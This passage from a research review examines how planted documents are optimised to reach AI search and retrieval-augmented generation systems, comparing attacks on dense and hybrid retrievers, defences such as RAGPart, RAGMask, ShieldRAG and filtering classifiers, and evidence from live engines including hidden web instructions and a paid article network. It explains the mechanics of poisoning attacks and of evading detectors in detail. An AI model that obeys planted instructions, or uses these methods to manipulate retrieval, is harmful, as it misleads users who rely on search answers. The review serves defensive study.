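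| E5-Mistral | 39.6% | 35.4% | −4.2 |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | −2.6 |
| SFR-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | −2.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | −2.0 |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | −0.4 |

The edits clearly lowered recall on six retrievers but barely lowered it on Qwen3. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's developers may have trained it to resist added text, but they have no direct evidence. Recall fell most on a bigger model from the same family as the substitute, so the attack's success probably depends partly on how similar the target encoder is to the substitute.

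Most of the other losses are small, so dilution could explain some of them, and the experiment had no control with a random string of the same length. The choice of string did matter on Qwen1.5-7B, where a simpler optimisation method lowered recall by only 1.8 points even though it used the query. Li and colleagues also looked at cases where the string had lowered a page's similarity to the query on the substitute. In 59% to 80% of those cases, depending on the subject, the similarity also fell on the target retrievers, but it fell by 0.05 or more in less than 8% of them.

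A writer who knows the query can promote a page by accident. In another comparison, the researchers showed a language model the query and the page and asked for words that would make the page rank lower. Recall instead rose by two to five points on all seven retrievers, probably because the model wrote about the subject of the query.

An attacker who does not know the query can hide a page more easily than promote it. Moving the page's vector away from its subject weakens its match to most questions on that subject at once, and many directions will work. To promote a page, the attacker has to move its vector closer to particular queries than the vectors of competing documents are. Kim and colleagues' rewriting model, which also worked without the query, unintentionally made pages harder to find.

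Li and colleagues tried promotion by reversing their method. They picked a random economics document and counted it as the only correct result for every economics query. The share of these queries that returned it in the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They expect the reversed method to be even less promising for moving a page up among others on the same subject.

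## Combining word matching and embeddings as a defence

Most programs that optimise planted text are designed for retrievers that rank documents by embeddings alone. A hybrid retriever also uses BM25, which scores word matches, so a planted document has to do well on a second score that the attacker may have ignored. The evidence suggests that adding BM25 can stop attackers who optimise only for embeddings, but does little against those who copy the query's words.

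### Why a high score on one measure may not carry over

A program that optimises text for an encoder picks tokens that move the document's vector towards the query's. Those tokens need not be words from the query, and BM25 scores only query words. Copying query words into a document raises its BM25 score, but in a dense retriever the surrounding text can outweigh them. That is why, in Tamber and Lin's tests, adding one copy of the query to a random web passage almost never got it into the top five.

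*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* gave early evidence of this gap. Fifty passages built for the encoder Contriever reached its top 20 for 99.4% of NQ queries, but none reached BM25's top 20 for any query. The researchers also tried optimising passages for BM25, each aimed at a group of similar queries. The resulting passages repeated a single common word and also failed on every query. Different questions share few words apart from common ones, which carry little weight in BM25.

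*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a tool for finding documents that match unusually many queries. The tool can examine word-matching and embedding scores separately.

Suppose a hybrid retriever puts its embedding and BM25 scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them, with a weight of $\alpha$ on the embedding score and $1-\alpha$ on BM25. A genuine page scores 0.80 on each, so its combined score is 0.80 for any $\alpha$. The table compares the genuine page with three versions of a planted document.

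| Document | Embedding score | BM25 score | Combined, α = 0.7 | Combined, α = 0.5 | Combined, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine page | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Planted, optimised for the encoder | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Planted, query copied in | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Planted, written for both scores | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The version optimised for the encoder would win under dense retrieval, and the version with the copied query would win under BM25. The last version scores slightly lower than the winner under each method, but it wins at all three hybrid weights.

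The weight α determines how high each score must be for the attack to work. Even with a perfect embedding score of 1, the planted document needs a BM25 score above $(0.80-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ to win, which is 0.33 at α = 0.7 and 0.71 at α = 0.3. But at α = 0.3, a document with a perfect BM25 score needs an embedding score of only 0.33, so no single weight is safest against both kinds of attacker.

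### Fifty attacks on a security forum

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested hybrid retrieval as a defence on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack planted two documents. The "sleeper" was mostly ordinary security advice, worded to link that subject to the attacker's, and the "trigger" contained the harmful instructions. A gradient-guided program adjusted the wording of both to improve their embeddings.

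Thornton counted how often both documents reached the top five for the target query. An attack succeeded overall only if the documents also stayed hidden, meaning they appeared for fewer than 30% of a set of harmless queries. A later attack optimised the documents for both embedding similarity and overlap with the query's words.

| Attack | Retriever | Corpus | Attacks | Both documents retrieved | Overall success |
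|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | Dense | 67,941 | 50 | 38% | 6% |
| Embedding only | Hybrid, all three weights | 67,941 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Both scores | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 20% |
| Both scores | Hybrid, α = 0.5 | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 36% |
| Both scores | Hybrid, α = 0.3 | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 44% |

The fall from 38% to 0% happened even when BM25 had only 30% of the weight. Thornton's explanation is that the program could raise a document's similarity to the query but had no guidance about which exact words would raise its BM25 score.

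However, requiring two documents makes the attack easier to stop. Under dense retrieval, at least one document reached the top five in 72% of attacks and both did in 38%, so the average for a single document was 55%. Thornton gives no such figure for hybrid retrieval, so the trigger may sometimes have reached the top five alone.

That could be enough to cause harm. In a separate frozen-context test, Thornton gave both the sleeper and trigger documents to five language models in 15 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 14 with Llama 4. The sleeper alone never produced malicious output, but Thornton didn't test the trigger alone.

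The sample is also small. With no successes in 50 independent attacks, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. Thornton describes three main scenarios with one target query each, so many of the 50 attacks may have shared a query. That would increase the uncertainty.

### Attacks that target both scores

Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval "significantly raises the attack bar" even against the joint attack, which succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, compared with 38% for the original attack on dense retrieval. But the 38% is the share of attacks in which both documents were retrieved, while the 20% to 44% is the share in which they were retrieved and also stayed hidden. On either measure, the joint attack succeeded more often against hybrid retrieval than the original attack did against dense retrieval.

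The joint attack faced a corpus 34 times smaller, so this result doesn't show that hybrid retrieval is useless. If 100 documents in the full corpus were strong competitors for a query, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about three of them, leaving two places in the top five for the planted documents. Thornton didn't run the original attack on the small sample or the joint attack on the full corpus, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from better optimisation.

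Thornton recommends giving BM25 at least half the weight. The results don't support that advice, since the original attack failed at every hybrid weight and the joint attack had its lowest overall success when BM25 had the least weight. The success rates of 20% and 44% represent only five and 11 successful attacks, so the difference could be chance. The retriever returned both documents at every weight, so the difference also comes entirely from how often they stayed hidden.

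Genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning, which Thornton didn't test, might do better because they need no gradients and could in principle optimise the combined score directly.

Hybrid retrieval made no difference in Thornton's test on FEVER, which used a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles. Documents optimised only for the encoder reached the top five together in all 25 attacks, under both dense and hybrid retrieval. Thornton reports this as 0% success because the documents also appeared for 92% to 100% of harmless queries, but all 25 attacks would count as successes for an attacker who only wants the documents read.

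Thornton attributes the FEVER result to the unusual vocabulary of the planted documents. An encyclopedia has few articles on topics like company login systems, so the planted documents had little competition on either the word-matching score or the embedding score.

### Why inserting keywords failed

Thornton also tried adding keywords to the planted documents, testing five keyword densities at each of five hybrid weights. None of the 25 combinations got both documents into the top five. This is puzzling because the joint attack also worked by adding words, and its documents ended up containing all of the query's keywords.

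Thornton argues that inserted keywords make the documents appear for harmless queries and reveal them to a detector. That might lower overall success, but it can't explain why the retriever failed to return them for the target query.

Word choice may be part of the reason. Only one of Thornton's four methods took keywords from the query. The others used distinctive terms, words associated with attacks, or random words from the corpus, which help under BM25 only if they appear in the query. Inserting words can also undo some of the earlier work on the embedding, whereas the joint program took both scores into account as it changed the text. Corpus size may matter too. Thornton doesn't state which corpus the keyword test used, but if it was the full one, the joint attack had a much easier task.

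Other experiments suggest that copying query words usually does work against a hybrid retriever. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) added pages with hidden instructions to SciFact. They built the pages in four ways, such as repeating the query's terms in the title or copying most of a relevant abstract. The pages reached the top ten in 94.1% of cases under BM25, 84.5% under the older vector method LSA and 91.6% under a hybrid of the two. Adding BM25 to LSA therefore made these pages easier to retrieve, but a modern encoder might give a different result.

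Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, found a smaller difference with a modern encoder, BGE. Their false passages opened with the user's question and repeated its key terms. Across 432 configurations, BGE retrieved a false passage about four percentage points less often than BM25 did. They didn't test a hybrid of the two.

Fluent documents on the query's subject may not need copied words. The documents in *SilentRetrieval* lost about five points when the researchers added BM25 to the dense retriever, far less than Thornton's documents did.

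Hybrid retrieval probably improves ordinary searches on average, though Thornton didn't measure this. *PILLAR* (2026) notes that Elasticsearch, OpenSearch, Weaviate and Azure AI Search all offer it as a standard feature. It also cites Anthropic's finding that adding BM25 cut the rate of failed searches from 3.7% to 2.9%. Few defences improve the system they protect, but systems that already use hybrid retrieval can't gain further protection by adopting it.

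### Averaging fragments and masking text

Other defences keep the dense retriever and change how it scores documents. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, propose two.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds each fragment separately and averages the vectors in different combinations. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten averaged vectors per document. The retriever runs ten searches, one for each combination, and returns the documents that appear most often. If the attacker's text is in one fragment, four of the ten averages exclude it, and that fragment makes up only a third of each of the other six. Embedding the fragments separately also helps prevent a copied query from having much more influence than its share of the words would suggest.

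RAGMask starts with more candidates than the system needs. It hides one stretch of each document at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity sharply, RAGMask removes that stretch and ranks the documents again.

To test both methods, Pathmanathan and colleagues took three random documents for each of 512 queries and added text to get them retrieved. The next table shows their results on NQ, which has about 2.7 million documents. Each cell gives the percentages with no defence, with RAGPart and with RAGMask, in that order.

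| Retriever | Clean search finds a relevant document | Attack with copied query retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78 / 54 / 69 | 78 / 3 / 4 |
| ANCE | 55 / 18 / 35 | 68 / 0 / 8 |
| Multilingual E5 | 94 / 76 / 80 | 73 / 0 / 9 |
| GTE-large | 69 / 49 / 59 | 63 / 2 / 4 |

RAGPart and RAGMask both stopped nearly all the attacks, including ones with gradient-optimised text and ones in which a language model worked the query's subject into the document. But on average, the share of clean searches that found a relevant document fell from 74% to 49% with RAGPart and to 61% with RAGMask. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this loss "minimal", but it is too large for that description.

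A likely reason is that genuine documents also tend to match a query through one or two sentences. RAGPart dilutes those sentences along with the attacker's text, and RAGMask may remove them.

The table also makes RAGMask look slightly better than it is, because the researchers hid one token at a time when measuring clean retrieval and ten at a time when measuring attacks. A separate test on FiQA used ten tokens for both. With a strict threshold for removing text, the success rate of the model-written attack fell from 95% to 7%, and clean retrieval fell from 74% to 66%. With a looser threshold, clean retrieval stayed at 73%, but 28% of the attacks succeeded.

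The planted documents were random, so they had little to do with the query once the added text lost its influence. A document written to give a false answer to the user's question would be relevant throughout, and Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop it.

They also argue that an attacker who adapted to RAGPart would need a fragment with an unusually long vector, which a filter could detect, but they didn't test this. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a vector-length filter on a version of Contriever, without RAGPart. It stopped nearly all the older attacks, but passages optimised to have shorter vectors still reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries.

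### Filtering documents after retrieval

Wei and colleagues' ShieldRAG uses BM25 to filter documents after dense retrieval instead of adding it to the ranking. It computes a BM25 score for each of the five retrieved documents and removes those that score below a lower limit or above an upper one. The idea is that too few query words suggest a false match in the embedding, and too many suggest copying.

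The formula doesn't quite do this. It takes its rarity weights from the five retrieved documents alone, so under the usual version a word in all five gets a weight of −2.4 and a word in only one gets 1.1. The filter keeps a document with none of the query's words, because its score of 0 is between the limits of −1.5 and 2. The lower limit instead removes documents whose query words also appear in most of the other results. That would catch several planted copies of one question, but could also remove genuine documents that all use the query's main word.

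After filtering, ShieldRAG has a language model answer the question from each remaining document separately, searches again for evidence about each answer, and combines that evidence with what the model learned in training. Wei and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on NQ, adding five documents that supported a false answer to each question. An undefended system gave the false answer 64% of the time, and ShieldRAG gave it 5% of the time. Without the filter, ShieldRAG gave it 12% of the time, so most of the protection came from the later steps.

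Accuracy on clean questions rose from 79% to 87% in the same setting but fell from 79% to 70% with a different generator and retriever. ShieldRAG also makes about nine model calls per question and takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as an ordinary system.

Wei and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the limits and had a language model rewrite the planted documents to score between them while still supporting the false answer. On HotpotQA, the average number of planted documents that survived the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 out of five, but the attack's success rate rose only from 20% to 27%. The second score was fairly easy to satisfy, but the later steps limited the damage. The test didn't include attackers who could see the system's final answers and adjust to them.

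Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier that combines a page's match to the query with signs of keyword stuffing and the likelihood that the text contains an instruction. The system removes pages that score above a threshold and replaces them with pages from further down the list. The effects below are averaged over the three retrievers.

| Filter | Planted page in the top ten | Change in clean nDCG@10 |
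|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | |
| Signs of keyword stuffing only | 14.4% | −0.111 |
| Likely instructions only | 41.7% | −0.007 |
| Combined classifier | 14.9% | −0.001 |

Filtering on keyword stuffing alone harmed clean searches, and so did Sung and colleagues' word-overlap filter. The combined classifier avoided nearly all of that damage, perhaps because scientific abstracts rarely contain anything that looks like an instruction. Manuals and recipes are full of instructions, so the classifier could do more harm there.

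The classifier had also seen all four types of page in training, and the attackers didn't adapt to it. Even so, with the hybrid retriever it let through about half of the pages whose payloads read like ordinary sentiment questions or conversational requests. Zhou and colleagues couldn't measure whether the filter prevented harm, because the two small language models they tested didn't clearly follow the planted instructions even without it.

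## Evidence from deployed search engines

Nearly all the experiments so far ran on search systems that the researchers built themselves. Companies that run public AI search engines keep their retrievers secret, and the engines may rank pages by links, reputation and freshness as well as by text. Outsiders see the question, the answer and usually the cited pages, but seldom the full list of candidate pages.

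To show that an attack works on a deployed search engine, a researcher has to establish that the page existed, that the engine retrieved it for a question a real user might ask, and that it changed the answer. The second is the hardest to establish because a new test page rarely ranks for any query, and raising its rank could mislead real users. Several researchers have therefore directed the engine to the page themselves.

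### Early tests on Bing Copilot and Perplexity

For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) published 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news on their lab's domain. They asked two AI search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to recommend a product. The pages didn't rank in ordinary web searches, so the researchers told the engines in their queries to search that domain.

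Bing Copilot recommended invented cameras 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% of the time when their pages contained hidden instructions. It recommended real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm 57.9% of the time. The pages changed the answers only for queries that named their site.

Nestaas and colleagues also tested a query that named no site. They added a footnote to their lab's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab's work. When asked about the lab, both engines repeated the claim and often left out the lab's main website, which was the top search result.

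All three facts hold here. However, the GitHub page already ranked near the top for the lab's name, and few other pages compete for such a query. The result fits the finding that edited pages often keep their rank, but it doesn't show that a new page could reach the model for a competitive query. The researchers report no success rate for this test.

In the same year, Pfrommer and colleagues tested TAP live on Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model with web access, using edited product pages that they hosted themselves. They report that payloads developed on their own prompts also promoted products there. But their formulation of the attack assumes that the search system has already selected the edited page, so the test is evidence about the step after retrieval and didn't measure how often edited pages survive retrieval. In the product-search pipeline that Yin and colleagues later built,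 nearly nine in ten listings with a TAP payload survived retrieval.

### Search spam on nine engines

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, started with pages that had already ranked against competing pages. They collected the top 50 Google results for each of 11,800 keywords and used classifiers to find pages with manipulated rankings.

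The final dataset contains 1,000 pages, 200 for each of five methods. Semantic confusion mixes copied legitimate text with illicit promotion. Redirection sends visitors from a compromised reputable site to a different site. Cloaking shows the search engine a different page from the one people see. Keyword stuffing fills a page with popular search terms, and a link farm is a network of low-quality sites that link to each other.

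The researchers then sent each page's keyword to nine AI search engines, three times each, and recorded the stage at which the page dropped out. Each percentage in the last two columns is a share of the pages that reached that stage.

| Engine | Engine didn't search | Page not retrieved | Page retrieved but not cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.8% | not separable | 100% |
| Gemini | 16.3% | not separable | 99.8% |
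| Perplexity | 4.6% | 98.2% | 64.7% |
| Komo | 4.2% | 94.9% | 67.3% |
| Open WebUI | 8.1% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Khoj | 30.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Storm | 0% | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| Perplexica | 0% | 100% | none retrieved |
| GPT Researcher | 1.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Average | 15.7% | 98.2% | 85.2% |

Overall, 99.78% of the attempts ended without a citation. Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main filter. Most of the pages did disappear at that stage, but the experiment has no comparison group of ordinary pages. Some of these engines use a different index from Google's, and they probably retrieve fewer than 50 pages per query. If an engine drew ten results at random from Google's top 50, 80% of the pages would be missing, whether they were spam or not.

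Query rewriting could also explain much of the loss. When Chen and colleagues sent the engines' rewritten queries back to Google, 98.16% of them failed to return the original spam page, so a loss of this size can occur without any spam filter in the AI engine. Even rewrites that barely changed the wording failed more than 90% of the time, but in laboratory tests rewording weakened planted texts only moderately. Some of the spam pages may have left Google's results between the two searches. The researchers don't report sending the original queries again, which would have shown how many.

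The first column isn't clear evidence of spam detection either. When ChatGPT didn't search for a keyword, 30.6% of the time it was refusing on safety grounds, because many of the keywords concerned illegal goods. In the other cases, it treated the bare keyword as a statement.

Keyword stuffing failed completely at retrieval on the seven engines with separate figures. But the researchers counted a page as keyword stuffing only if it contained at least ten trending search terms. Such pages resemble the generic keyword lists in Badhe and colleagues' experiment more than a page that copies one likely question, so the result doesn't show that a query anchor would fail on a live engine.

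Semantic confusion was the most successful technique. Komo retrieved 17% of the pages that used it and cited about a quarter of those it retrieved, or 4.5% of the total. These pages contain a lot of legitimate text, which may be why they were retrieved and cited more often. The test counted citations, so it doesn't establish how often a spam page changed an answer's content.

### A competition on one site

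*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao et al., 2026) cites this work as evidence that deployed engines filter out classical spam but that manipulation aimed at the generator still works. The finding about the generator comes from a separate experiment in which the pages didn't have to compete with the open web.

Chen and colleagues put 450 pages on a domain they controlled, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. They told the engines to search only that domain and recommend products from it. The pages were divided into nine groups of 50. One group was unmodified, one used semantic confusion, and each of the others used a technique designed for AI search. The table shows what share of the pages cited by an engine came from each of five groups.

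| Engine | Unmodified | Likely search queries added | Shorter paragraphs | More focus on the product | Question-and-answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Komo | 2.4% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Khoj | 15.3% | 16.5% | 22.4% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| Storm | 14.0% | 16.3% | 8.1% | 5.9% | 13.1% |
| Perplexica | 19.4% | 0% | 51.6% | 12.9% | 0% |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 24.3% | 59.5% | 0% | 5.4% |

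A technique that made no difference would have a share of about 11%. Shorter paragraphs did best on four engines, and an extra level of subheadings did best on Khoj and Storm. The researchers designed both techniques for the retrieval stage. The techniques they designed for the generator, shown in the last two columns, each beat the unmodified pages on only two of the six engines. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that manipulation aimed at the generator succeeds where spam fails.

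The percentages are shares of the citations that occurred, however few, so they also aren't success rates. Perplexity's shares are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests eight citations in total. Open WebUI retrieved some of the pages but cited none, and ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open them.

The most interesting result for first-stage retrieval is in the column for added search queries. The researchers had a language model guess how an engine would rewrite the user's question, then added those guesses to the page. These pages had a larger share than the unmodified pages on five of the six engines. This suggests that copying query words can still help when an engine rewrites the query, at least for a page competing with 449 similar ones.

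Li and colleagues' own attacks got the edited page used as a source in 50.3% of answers, averaged over five recent models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But this was a frozen-context test, in which a reranker chose five of ten fixed candidates.

### Links and reputation

A live engine can rank a page low even when its text matches the query perfectly. Suppose an engine weights text match at 0.6 and reputation at 0.4. An established page that scores 0.80 for text and 0.70 for reputation gets 0.76 overall. A page on a new domain that scores 0.95 for text and 0.10 for reputation gets only 0.61. If its author publishes the same text on a site with a reputation of 0.70, it gets 0.85 and ranks above the established page.

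These weights are invented, since no engine publishes its own, but some evidence suggests that AI engines favor well-known sites. Chen and colleagues compared the sites that AI engines retrieved for trending queries with those in Google's results. Most of the AI engines returned more pages from the 5,000 most popular domains than Google did, and ChatGPT's share of authoritative links was nearly 50% higher than Google's. They warn that this helps attackers who can compromise a reputable site or post comments on it.

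Among pages that appeared in both Google's results and an AI engine's, those that ranked relatively higher in the AI engine had 15% more internal links and 19% more images and other media. These features may simply be common on good sites. When the researchers added internal links to their own test pages, those pages had a smaller share of citations than the unmodified ones on three of the six engines. But the test pages were all on one domain, so the test couldn't measure the effect of the domain's reputation.

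### A network of paid articles

The best evidence about open competition comes from people who sell places in AI answers. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates a Chinese business that writes promotional articles for clients and publishes them on platforms where anyone can post. The articles praise products and contain no hidden commands.

The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them. They searched the platforms for other clients those accounts had named, found more accounts that way, and repeated the process. They accepted an account if it showed signs of coordination, such as promoting several clients, copying titles from other accounts or posting about the same client on the same day.

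This produced 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 that Tang and colleagues analysed had published 466,357 promotional articles. Only the two articles they had ordered were known to be paid for, and software classified most of the others as promotional. In a manual check of 72 accounts, the rule accepted 60 of the 65 that belonged to the network, but also five of the seven that didn't. The totals are therefore estimates.

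The network's accounts on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, had a median of nine followers, so the articles depended on search engines and assistants finding them.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants for recommendations in product categories that the network promoted, without naming any site or client. They traced the cited pages to the network at three levels. The strict level counts only pages by known network accounts, the extended level adds likely copies elsewhere, and the broad level adds any page that names the client, including independent coverage. The last two columns come from a second set of questions and show how often answers named a client of the network and how often they named a leading brand in the same category.

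| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Client named | Leader named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
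| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| All | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% | 52% | 68% |

This shows that live assistants retrieved and cited some of the network's pages without being told where to look. Tang and colleagues state that all nine assistants cited the network, but for ChatGPT this is true only at the broad level, which can't distinguish paid articles from genuine coverage. They tested ChatGPT and Gemini through older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

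The shares would probably be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose categories that the network targeted and based the questions' wording on its article titles. The articles therefore already matched the questions well. The network's authors also write for such questions. In 2026, half of the titles that ranked or recommended products repeated the query keyword.

The platform seems to have mattered as well as the text. Among accounts that had promoted the clients, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao, which Baidu owns, but only 4 of 391 on Bilibili. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao. A platform's reputation can apparently make up for an author's lack of one, though Baidu may also just index its own platform more thoroughly.

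Freshness is harder to assess because none of these studies isolates its effect. The network's writers seem to think it helps. In 2026, 51% of its product-ranking titles on Bilibili contained the year, up from 11% in 2021.

### Whether the articles changed the answers

The naming rates don't settle this question, because a client may appear in an answer through independent coverage or the model's training data. Comparing clients with category leaders doesn't help much, since leading brands are famous for other reasons. A better comparison would be with similar small brands that hadn't bought articles, or with the same clients before they bought any.

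Answers in the first set named the client 59% of the time when a cited page did, and 15% of the time otherwise. This is consistent with the cited pages influencing the answers, but a well-known client would also appear more often in both. Clients with more articles weren't named more often, either among the 14 clients in the second set or in a separate test of 40 others. Perhaps a few well-placed articles are enough to get a client named.

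The evidence is more specific for one client, a bicycle brand. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles about it, many ranking it as the "king" of a traditional hierarchy of five makers. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from one of the network's articles. Google AI Overviews instead named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The campaign probably influenced Wenxin's and Gemini's answers, since they share its wording, but a car website had published the same hierarchy, and Tang and colleagues couldn't tell who had copied whom.

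The closest thing to a complete demonstration is a broadcast on Chinese state television in March 2026. According to Tang and colleagues, it showed a paid service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. Because the product was invented, the assistants must have got it from the articles about it. However, the broadcast does not show how often such attempts fail, and the task would have been easier if few other pages covered that product category. Tang and colleagues also invented a company, but they used the articles about it only to trace accounts.

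### Hidden instructions on the public web

The network's articles wouldn't appear in most counts of prompt injection, because researchers find injections by searching for typical commands. Khodayari and colleagues found most of their examples of planted instructions by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 such phrases. About one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction, and these pages came from only 285 hosts.

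Many of the instructions were in places that a search index may ignore. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page. In the researchers' full collection, about 70% were in headers, comments, metadata or other parts that a browser doesn't display. If the retriever scores only the visible text, such an instruction can't weaken the page's match to a query. But if the generator also receives only the visible text, the instruction won't reach it.

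Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often models followed injected instructions, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. They gave each model a page to summarise, so the trials did not test whether a search engine would select the page. Compliance reached 8% among smaller models when the researchers supplied the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when they kept the page's structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main text.

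In April 2026, Google described a scan it had run of Common Crawl, which archives two to three billion pages a month but omits most social media. SecurityWeek reports that the company looked for known injection patterns and used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. The scan found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search optimisation and some malicious instructions. A summary on daily.dev reports a 32% rise in malicious detections between November 2025 and February 2026, though most of the injections were unsophisticated.

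Neither the scans nor the summarisation trials measure how often a live engine retrieves an injected page for a natural query. Search companies are best placed to find out, because they can check their logs for the pages the scans identified.
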